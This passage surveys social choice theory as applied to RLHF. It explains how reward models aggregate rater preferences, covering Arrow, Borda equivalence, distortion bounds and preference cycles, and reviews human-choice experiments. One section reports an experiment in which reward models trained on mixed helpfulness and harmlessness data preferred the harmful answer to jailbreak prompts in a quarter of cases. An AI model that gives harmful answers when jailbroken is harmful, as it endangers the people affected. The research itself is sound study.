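According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. That is a strong reading, because the theorem shows that every rule breaks a condition for some possible set of rankings, but not that it does so often. Arrow also described his conditions as value judgements. The independence condition requires the group rankings before and after a change in tastes to resemble each other, but in 1952 the economist Ian Little questioned whether they need to at all. A developer with one fixed set of raters might agree with Little, though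 most developers would like to know how much their results depend on which raters they hired.

### Misreporting

People may also have reasons to report false rankings. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's reported rankings. If people may report any ranking and at least three options can win, then either the same person always gets their favorite among the options that can win, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting.

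In a Borda count with four answers, each voter's ranking gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first to last. If two voters rank them ABCD and a third ranks them BACD, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the third voter instead claims that her ranking is BCDA, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7. She can get her first choice by lying because she knows that A and B are close and that C and D have no chance.

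### Admitting more information than rankings

Arrow's framework leaves out how much people care. Suppose two users slightly prefer a breezy answer about a medicine, while a third needs the longer answer because it mentions a dangerous interaction. Any rule that uses only rankings has to treat this case the same as one in which the first two care a great deal and the third hardly cares at all.

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to utility numbers and asked which comparisons between people would avoid the impossibility result. The result still holds if each person's utility is measured separately, so that multiplying one person's scores by ten can't change the group's ranking. If levels of utility are comparable across people, a rule can favor the option whose worst-off person does best, and if differences are comparable, it can add utilities up.

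Such comparisons can be rough. In Ann and Ben's original table, A beats B by two points for Ann and loses by one point for Ben, so A has the higher total unless a point of Ben's is worth at least two of Ann's. Someone who is sure only that it is worth less than two can still choose A. Sen called this *partial comparability*. It answers part of Robbins's objection, since ruling out extreme ratios requires less knowledge than finding the exact one, but somebody still has to judge which ratios are extreme. Arrow wrote in 1951 that it "seems to make no sense" to add up different people's utilities, but Manski points out that by 1978 Arrow was willing to adopt the utilitarian viewpoint for the purposes of a paper.

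Sen also argued that utilities leave out things that matter, such as who is entitled to make a choice. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* retells his example of a prude, a libertine and a controversial book. The prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that the libertine reads it. The libertine's first choice is that the prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. If each decides about his own reading, "nobody" beats "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" beats "nobody". But both prefer "the prude reads it" to "the libertine reads it", so respecting their shared preference completes a cycle. The chapter compares this to disputes over what AI systems should show to other people.

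### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from premises that don't mention comparisons between people. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that so do those of a planner who judges on behalf of the group. He also assumed a form of the Pareto criterion: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the planner. It follows that the planner's utility for each option is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, explain that Harsanyi avoids Arrow's impossibility result by admitting only preferences that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and by dropping Arrow's independence condition.

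If two gambles give each person the same expected score, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the planner. The planner's score must therefore depend only on the list of individual scores. A half-and-half mix of two gambles has an expected score midway between theirs, for each person and for the planner. The only functions that preserve averages in this way are weighted sums plus a constant.

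Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey stress that the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply Ben's scores by ten and divide his weight by ten, the planner's ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes a common unit.

Sen, and later John Weymark, raised a deeper objection, that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism even if its premises are true. Utilitarians want to maximize total welfare, but the scores in the theorem only represent preferences over gambles. The rater in the earlier example gave a short correct answer 0.9 because she would swap it only for a gamble with at least a 90% chance of the detailed one. The short answer may benefit her almost as much as the detailed one, or it may give her half the benefit and she dislikes risk. In the second case, adding up scores like hers counts the first half of the benefit as 0.9 and the second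 half as only 0.1, so it gives priority to people who have little. A planner might want that priority, but it isn't the same as maximizing total welfare.

Harsanyi defended his approach by arguing that a fair judge should choose as if she had an equal chance of being any member of the group. Choices under risk would then be the right measure of how much people's gains count. But the judge still has to compare being one member with being another, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't remove the need for comparisons between people.

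Peter Diamond challenged the premise about the planner in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two patients who would benefit equally. With equal weights, the weighted sum is the same whether the first patient gets the dose for certain or a coin toss decides. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and a planner who agrees violates the axioms. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make a related point about language models. A model that always answers a controversial question the same way will always leave out some considerations on one side, so varying its answers may be fairer.

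Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. In their example, 90% of one group favors option A and 70% of an equally large group favors B. If everyone's preference is equally strong, adding utilities selects A every time. If the second group's preferences are three times as strong, it selects B every time. Averaging the choices selects A 60% of the time in both cases. This method doesn't need a common unit for different people's utilities, but it has to choose at random and gives no extra weight to people who care more.

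### Restricting what people may prefer

Arrow's proof relies on rankings like those in Condorcet's example. If such rankings can't occur, majority voting may work. In 1948 Duncan Black studied *single-peaked preferences*, where the options lie on a line and each person has a favorite point and likes options less as they get further from it in either direction.

Suppose three raters would most like answers of 100, 300 and 900 words. If their preferences are single-peaked, the first rater prefers 300 words to 900, and the third prefers 300 to 100. So 300 words beats each of the others by two votes to one. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favorite beats every other option in a majority vote. Choosing the middle of the reported favorites also removes the incentive to lie. The rater who wants 900 words gains nothing by claiming to want 5,000, because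 the middle stays at 300.

Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's rankings cannot be single-peaked, however we arrange the options. Whichever option we put in the middle, one voter ranks it last, which is impossible if preferences are single-peaked.

Answers differ in tone and caution as well as length, and with several dimensions majorities can cycle again. Preferences may not be single-peaked even on one dimension. For example, someone with a medical question might prefer either a full answer or a clear refusal to a vague half-answer.

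### Giving up a condition

Weakening the requirement that the group's ranking be transitive helps little. Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, the rule gives power to an oligarchy, each of whose members can veto any group preference. Reward models can't use this weaker requirement anyway, because numerical scores always produce a transitive ranking.

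Conitzer and colleagues conclude that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening Arrow's independence, as the Borda count does. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, so ranking options by total points is the same as ranking them by the share of comparisons they win. Reward models trained on pooled comparisons also rank answers this way under ideal conditions. *Aggregation* describes a weaker version of independence that the Borda count satisfies, in which the result for two options may also depend on how many others each person places between them. That number could roughly indicate how strongly a person prefers one to the other, but it depends on which other options are on the list.

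*Condorcet methods* select the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. This option can differ from the Borda winner. For example, if three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, A beats both rivals by three votes to two, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 because two voters put A last and nobody puts B last. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether a majority's favorite should beat an option with broader support.

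When majorities cycle, Condorcet methods need a further step. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known rules pick three different winners:

| Rule | Procedure | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Add up points | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places and recount | A, B, C |
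| Ranked pairs (a Condorcet method) | Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle | B, C, A |

The rankings alone don't show which winner is right.

### What carries over to AI training

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the standard theory of elections with preference learning:

| | Elections in the standard theory | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Practically unlimited prompts and answers |
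| People | A fixed set of voters | A sample of raters, who may not represent the population |
| Input | Often a full ranking from each voter | Comparisons of a few answers per rater |
| Output | One winner or several | A score for any answer, including new ones |

Arrow's theorem still applies despite these differences, and it also holds for an unlimited list of options. If every rater compared all the answers to a prompt, combining their rankings into one would be exactly the problem Arrow studied, and having less data cannot make that problem easier.

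But preference learning has a missing-data problem that elections don't have. OpenAI's 40 contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. If each prompt went to one contractor, nobody knows what the majority would have said about any particular pair of answers. The reward model has to infer the majority's preference from other people's judgements of other answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* says the reward model must generalize to new answers, to new prompts, and from the raters to a broader population. The survey adds that the trained model's behavior matters most in the end, and a reward model that combines preferences well can still produce a model that doesn't.

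Dai and Fleisig distinguish predicting people's preferences about new answers from deciding how to combine conflicting preferences. They wrote in 2024 that research had focused almost entirely on prediction. Accurate prediction is weak evidence that preferences are combined well. If 60% of people prefer A to B, no reward model can predict more than 60% of their choices correctly. A model that always ranks A above B reaches this limit, whether or not the 40% who prefer B have a stronger claim.

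Some principles from voting theory still apply. Dai and Fleisig extend unanimity to unseen answers, so that if everyone in the population prefers one answer to another by more than some margin, the preferred answer's score should be higher by more than that margin. Other principles, such as the rule that an option most voters rank first must win, have no clear equivalent when there is no single winner. Dai and Fleisig also suggest adapting *distortion*, which measures how much utility a voting rule could lose in the worst case because it lacks information about how strongly people feel. For example, someone may prefer both longer answers and answers free of gender stereotypes, but care much more that the model learns the second preference.

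They consider misreporting less urgent than in elections because there are so many options and the output is a score. They cite work on sorting items into two classes, a simpler task, in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the result substantially. This may be less reassuring with a small workforce, since 10% of 40 contractors is four people.

A language model also doesn't have to treat everyone alike, whereas an election usually binds all voters to one result. Dai and Fleisig contrast explaining a math problem with discussing a conspiracy theory. A model could explain the math differently to each user without overriding anyone's preferences. Where one judgement must apply to all users, developers have to choose a rule for combining preferences. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda count often works well but that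 key moral decisions might call for majority rule.

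## Theorems on reward models trained on pooled comparisons

A reward model receives only a prompt and an answer, but a rater's choice also depends on other things, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The clearest example is who the rater is. Others are the day of the week, a passing mistake, or an instruction to judge harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Hidden context can therefore come from failures of stability or context-independence as well as from disagreement between people, and these causes can look the same in pooled data.

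### Which answer gets the highest score

Suppose raters compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, the data are unlimited, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted Bradley-Terry scores then rank the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others. Rajkumar and Agarwal found similar results in 2014 without considering hidden context.

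The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit under the Bradley-Terry loss, the scores predict as many wins for each answer as it actually had. (A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best fit exists, and doesn't affect the ranking.) Suppose A won more comparisons than B in total. If A's score were no higher than B's, the formula would predict no more wins for A than for B, which contradicts the data. So A must have the higher score.

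This can overrule a majority. Take the earlier example in which A beats both rivals but B wins the Borda count, with 60% of raters ranking the answers ABC and 40% ranking them BCA:

| Pair | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so B comes out 0.3 points ahead of A. Without C in the data, the same raters would have put A 0.4 points ahead of B, so adding C reversed the order even though no rater's preference between A and B changed.

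The order also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other two pairs, A and B tie. If they compare A with B more often than that, A leads. A developer who chooses which answers to show together therefore also influences which one ranks first, possibly without knowing it.

Because the fitted scores follow the Borda count, raters also have the same reason to misreport as voters under that rule.

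### When the score follows average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda count with average utility, which assumes that we can put different people's gains and losses on one scale. They imagine a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But an answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons with one that leaves it out, so it scores 1.4 points lower. If the 20% gained 1,000 units each, the scores would be the same.

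Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove an identity that explains the difference. The Borda count replaces each rater's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that rater's ranking of all the answers, and averages the percentiles. Someone who finds an answer disastrous and someone who merely likes it least both put it at the bottom. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, very high and very low ones count for less than they would in an average of utilities. This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, which they think could be dangerous to cater to.

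The score can rank answers differently from average utility even when the majority in every pair prefers the answer with the higher average. In their counterexample, 60% of raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats both B and C with 60% of the choices, and B beats C with 90%. But A wins 60% of its comparisons overall and B wins 65%, so B gets the highest score.

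Each rater's utility for an answer equals the answer's average utility plus a deviation. If the deviations for different answers are independent and come from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank the answers by average utility, provided that any difference in average utility, however small, affects some choices. Many distributions meet this last condition, including the normal and uniform distributions.

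These conditions are more plausible for careless errors than for differences in taste. A rater who misreads one answer may read the next one correctly, so her errors could be independent. But a rater who enjoys one detailed answer will probably enjoy another, and the Pell Grant matters enormously to some users, unlike most other content. When the conditions fail, the scores may still rank answers by average utility, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

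No fitting method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. If each rater chooses the answer they value more, half choose B in both populations. Any method that uses only these choices must therefore rank A and B the same way in both, and will be wrong in at least one.

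### How much average utility can be lost

In that proof, each rater always picks the answer she values more. If raters sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when the difference is large, their choices contain some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far this helps. In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

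P(A over B) = σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B))

The number k measures how consistently people choose. When k is 5, someone choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

A method's *distortion* is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of what was achievable. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

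d = (k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

even with unlimited data. This is 2.5 when k is 5 and 5.0 when k is 10. RLHF that can move as far as it likes from its starting model has a distortion of at most d², or 6.4 and 25, and Gölz and colleagues show that it is always worse than d once there are three or more answers. The worst case gets worse as people become more consistent, because people who rarely make mistakes reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

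A population of the kind used in their proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. With k at 5, the first group picks A over any rival 99.3% of the time and the second group does so 38% of the time, so together they pick A half the time. All the other pairs also split evenly, so the data contain nothing that distinguishes A. A method trained on them can only choose arbitrarily and will usually pick another answer, which gives users 0.08 on average instead of the 0.20 they would get from A.

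RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to its reference model. Suppose k is 10 and there are three answers with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of users | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A's average utility is about ten times B's. Suppose also that C appears in the data a thousand times as often as A or B, so almost every comparison involving A or B is against C. The 99% almost never pick A or B over C. The 1% pick B over C almost every time but pick A over C only half the time. B therefore beats C in 1% of comparisons and A beats C in 0.5%, so B's fitted score is about 0.6 points higher than A's. If the reference model almost never gives answer C, training cannot move the model far towards C and moves it towards B rather than A.

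Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with k. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed k. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses win rates instead of scores, keeps the distortion at d in all these settings.

The extreme examples rely on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. In practice, the compared answers often come from the model about to be trained, as they did for InstructGPT. The lower bound for unrestricted RLHF still applies in that case, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be.

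The results also apply to Arena's ranking of language models, which uses Bradley-Terry scores. When k is large, a lower-ranked model could be about k times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one. Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which worries Gölz and colleagues because the ranking depends on which models are compared with each other.

### Why single comparisons do not reveal types of rater

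One way to reduce the loss would be to sort raters into groups with similar preferences and fit a score for each group. Anonymous single comparisons don't contain enough information for this. Consider two populations:

| | Half the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First population | BAC | CAB |
| Second population | ABC | CBA |

In both populations, every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. A is the compromise in the first population, where nobody ranks it last, and B is the compromise in the second. But no number of pooled comparisons is enough to distinguish the two populations from each other, or from people who choose by flipping a coin.

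Asking each rater to compare A with B and A with C would solve the problem in this example, because everyone who picks B over A also picks A over C in the first population but C over A in the second. Gölz and colleagues note that their lower bound for all methods holds only when each user supplies one comparison. With more comparisons per user, a complex method might use the correlations between one person's answers, but the bound still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote.

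Pooled data also limit which voting rules a developer can apply. They don't support a rule that counts first places, because they don't show that nobody ranks A first in the first population while half the raters do in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count (or a rescaled version of it) can be computed from the shares that each answer wins against each other answer. Some rules of other kinds can also be computed from these shares, such as Copeland's rule, which compares how many majority votes each answer wins and loses. A developer who dislikes the Borda count could therefore predict the shares and apply a different rule to them.

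### Voting axioms that the fit can break

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can have any score, but a real reward model has to score all answers with one network, which can restrict the scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such a restriction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. In their model, each answer's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. This resembles the last layer of a reward model, which computes a weighted sum of features extracted by the rest of the network. Each rater ranks all the answers using their own weights, but fitting has to find one set of weights for everybody.

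Ge and colleagues consider two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that an answer rank above another if everyone prefers it, which is Arrow's weak Pareto condition. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting and fitting with a wide class of other loss functions can violate both axioms.

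Without the restriction on scores, the Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, because an answer that everyone prefers to another wins more comparisons. But it fails majority consistency even then. In the earlier example with raters who rank ABC and BCA, the majorities agree with the ranking ABC, but the fitted scores give BAC.

The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, and a simplified version of their construction shows how it happens. Suppose that the two features are detail and warmth:

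| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Sixty percent of raters give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, so they rank the answers ABC. The other 40% give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0, so they rank the answers CBA. Fitting one set of weights to everyone's choices gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of 0.

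We now add a slightly altered copy of each answer. All three copies have 0.01 less detail, and C's copy also has 0.005 more warmth. The first group prefers C's copy to C because the extra warmth raises its value to them by 0.015, while the missing detail lowers it by only 0.01. The second group prefers the copy because it has less detail. Such small differences have little effect on the loss, so the fitted weights barely change, and they give C's copy a lower score than C even though every rater prefers the copy.

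The mistake in this example is tiny because the two answers are nearly identical. The theorem doesn't establish how large such mistakes can get or how often they occur. It also assumes the features are fixed, whereas training a reward model usually changes the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom to fit the raters' choices.

A loss that counts only majorities satisfies one axiom but not the other, Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums, any rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They then construct a rule that satisfies both axioms by adapting Copeland's rule and requiring it to respect unanimous preferences.

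### How often majorities form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. This is a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry formula. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Any cycle of more than three answers includes three that form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to check every set of three.

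Three answers can be ranked in six ways. When Liu and colleagues randomly chose the share of raters holding each ranking, about 6% of the results contained a cycle. They also proved that if at least three raters each draw a ranking at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

Suppose three raters each rank 300 answers at random, and we divide the answers into 100 separate groups of three. Each group has the 1 in 18 chance of a cycle mentioned earlier, so the chance that no group contains one is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The chance of no cycle among all 300 answers is even lower, because answers from different groups can also form cycles.

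People don't rank answers at random. Almost everyone will put a correct explanation above gibberish, and cycles are impossible if preferences are single-peaked. Liu and colleagues concede that uniformly random rankings can be unrealistic, and extend the result to a model in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and a rater ranks the answers from the top down, picking each next one from those remaining with a chance proportional to its weight. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches 100% as answers are added.

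This extension is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. In the weighted model, the chance that a random rater prefers answer A to answer B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The population as a whole therefore has no cycles. Cycles appear because a fixed panel of raters judges more and more answers, many of them nearly equal in weight, so some of the panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance. If the aim is to represent the wider population, a reward model that removes these cycles is correcting sampling errors. With more raters and unequal weights, the cycles would gradually disappear.

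Cycles in a whole population require lasting disagreements of the kind in Condorcet's example. Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) for cyclic preferences in real data, but their theorem does not establish how common such disagreements are among people who rate AI answers. Even a single cycle among thousands of answers is a failure under the theorem. A score must contradict at least one majority in each cycle of three, but it can agree with the other two, so it may still be right about the great majority of pairs.

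### Near-copies of the same answer

The theorems so far concern choices between two answers. When people choose among more than two, a reward model that assumes Luce's independence infers the wrong preferences if some of the answers are near-copies, as in the earlier example of three informative answers and one concise one.

Xu and colleagues tested that example on one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, using GPT-4 in place of the raters. After training on 800 queries with two answers each, the reward model predicted about 70% of the choices in new pairs. After training on 800 queries with four answers each, it predicted fewer than half, which is worse than guessing. In both cases, the simulated raters had picked an informative answer about 70% of the time.

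They also proved a general result for a simple model with two styles of answer, in which each rater cares only about style. Suppose that the language model writes the more popular style 80% of the time, and that each query contains a random sample of its answers. The share of raters who must prefer the popular style for it to get the higher score depends on the size of the query:

| Answers per query | Share of raters needed |
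|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 4 | more than 66% |
| 10 | more than 78% |

If 60% of raters prefer one style, training on pairs will favor it, but training on sets of four will teach the language model to write in the other style almost every time. The better the model already is at writing in the style most raters prefer, the more near-copies in that style each query contains, and the larger the majority must be for training to favor it.

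Pairs largely avoid this problem. When a pair has one answer in each style, people's choices split according to how many prefer each style, and a pair in the same style gives no information about which style people prefer.

Some other methods fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* is meant to reflect the range of people's preferences. It trains the model so that the ratio of two answers' probabilities matches the ratio of raters who prefer each. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of two styles. If each style has ten possible answers, the trained model uses the first style 60% of the time, as intended. If the first style has ten and the second has a hundred, the model uses the first only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, because a long message can be worded in many more ways than a short one.

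Reward models fitted to pairs have a related weakness, which follows from the Borda theorem. Adding flawed copies of a response can raise it above one that most raters prefer. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters rank ABC and 40% rank BCA, C could be a copy of B with a mistake in it. Each rater ranks A either above both or below both, so A wins 60% of its comparisons on average however many flawed copies there are. Everyone prefers B to its flawed copies, so each one raises B's average, which is 70% with one copy and 94% with nine. An exact copy would not put B ahead of A, because B would beat it only half the time.

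This matters when one approach to a question has more flawed versions in the data than another. If A had as many flawed versions as B, A would keep its lead. Answers sampled from a language model could well have this imbalance, since a model often produces many variations on the approach it uses most, but the theorem doesn't establish how often the imbalance changes which approach wins.

### From worst cases to ordinary data

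A worst-case theorem proves only that a method fails for at least one population. To estimate how often reward models fail in practice, we would need to know how strongly people disagree, whether those in the minority care more, and which answers they compare. The theorems also mostly consider one prompt at a time with unlimited comparisons, while real datasets have many prompts with few comparisons each. A reward model trained on such data has to generalize across prompts, which can introduce further errors or fill in some of the missing context.

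Siththaranjan and colleagues came across the second possibility in an experiment with a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves could infer from the prompt which standard applied, so the raters' instructions weren't fully hidden context, even though the model didn't receive them. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful answers, and most in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests.

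They had to create the problem to study it, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. After that, the prompt no longer showed which standard had been used. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. They then trained three reward models and tested them on 187 *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Each came with one safe answer and one harmful one.

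| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases, as one would expect if helpfulness sometimes outweighs harm in a pooled score. In the original data, the prompt supplied much of the missing context. A prompt is less likely to supply the rater's income or politics, because people who differ in these can judge answers to the same prompt.

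## Laboratory experiments on human choice

A random utility model can describe someone whose answers change, as long as the changes follow no pattern. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have run experiments to find out when the changes do follow a pattern. Most of these experiments used gambles or consumer products, because an experimenter can set their features exactly and then change one thing, such as the wording, while keeping the options the same.

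### Asking the same question again

The best-known evidence on stability comes from a survey rather than a laboratory. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

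Converse found that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 as well as their answers in 1958 did. If people had been changing their minds between interviews, which were about two years apart, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. He concluded that some people had a fixed view and nearly everyone else answered at random each time. For example, if 30% of people have a fixed view and 70% flip a coin, 65% will take the same side twice. His explanation fitted almost perfectly for a question about the government's role in housing and electric power. It fitted less well for other questions, where a small third group seemed to have changed their minds.

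Researchers call answers without an opinion behind them *non-attitudes*. Random non-attitudes do limited damage to a reward model. Suppose the 30% with a fixed view all prefer A, and the rest flip a coin. A wins 65% of the time, so the fitted gap is only 0.6 points, but A still gets the higher score. Suppose instead that B is longer and that people without a view pick the longer answer 80% of the time. A's share falls to 44%, and B gets the higher score even though everyone with an opinion prefers A.

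Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that ambiguous questions could produce the same instability in people with firm opinions. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, tested this with 475 Americans who answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging the four answers, which should remove much of the error that comes from any single question, raised the correlation between the two interviews from 0.43 to 0.61. They then grouped people by whether they knew which presidential candidate was further left on each question. The correlation was 0.88 for people who got all four right both times and 0.36 for those who got none right. If ambiguous questions were the main cause of the instability, the two groups should have had similar correlations.

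Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues. They don't claim that knowledge makes opinions stable, since people who care about an issue may learn where the candidates stand, and others may adopt their party's position. Question format probably matters too. *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching* examines how labels on the answer options and other features affect the reliability of survey answers. Its findings cast doubt on the common belief that party loyalties are more persistent than views on policy.

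Experiments with gambles can repeat a question much sooner. When researchers such as John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) offered people the same pairs of gambles more than once, they commonly switched their choice 15 to 30% of the time. Someone who picks her favorite 82 to 92% of the time, independently on each occasion, would switch about that often. A Bradley-Terry model can represent this with a gap of 1.5 to 2.4 points between the two gambles' scores.

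The amount of noise varies between pairs. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden reported in 1998 that a single error rate for all questions fits badly, because people hardly ever choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. Similarly, in the earlier example of the corrected spelling mistake, a rater almost always prefers the corrected version of an answer but wavers between answers that take different approaches.

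### Preferences formed while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options and construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The political scientist John Zaller similarly argued that survey respondents hold conflicting considerations and answer from the ones that come to mind. If someone has seven reasons to support a policy and three to oppose it, and answers from one reason recalled at random, she will support the policy 70% of the time, much as a random utility model would predict. But if the question mentions taxes, and all three opposing reasons concern taxes, she may oppose the policy nearly every time.

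Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this work to people who rate AI outputs. They accept that if a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object that a random utility model cannot distinguish such a rater from one who has no preference, or from one whose choices depend on wording or order.

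Changing how the experimenter asks about the same options tests Slovic's account better than repeating the question, because people can improvise the same answer twice. If people were merely reporting a stable ranking, the change should make little difference.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared people's choices between paired bets with their bids for each bet. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a lower chance of a large one.

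| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If students ranked the bets consistently, the bet they chose would also get the higher price. But 73% of the students gave the long shot a higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, while 83% never priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, since students who reversed had rated their original preferences just as strong as students who didn't had rated theirs.

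Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless mistakes could produce this pattern. They assumed that each student had one true preference in each pair and sometimes misreported it, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing. No combination of rates fitted the data exactly. The nearest fit had half the true preferences on each side, in which case the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. They were far from equal in all three experiments:

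| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% |

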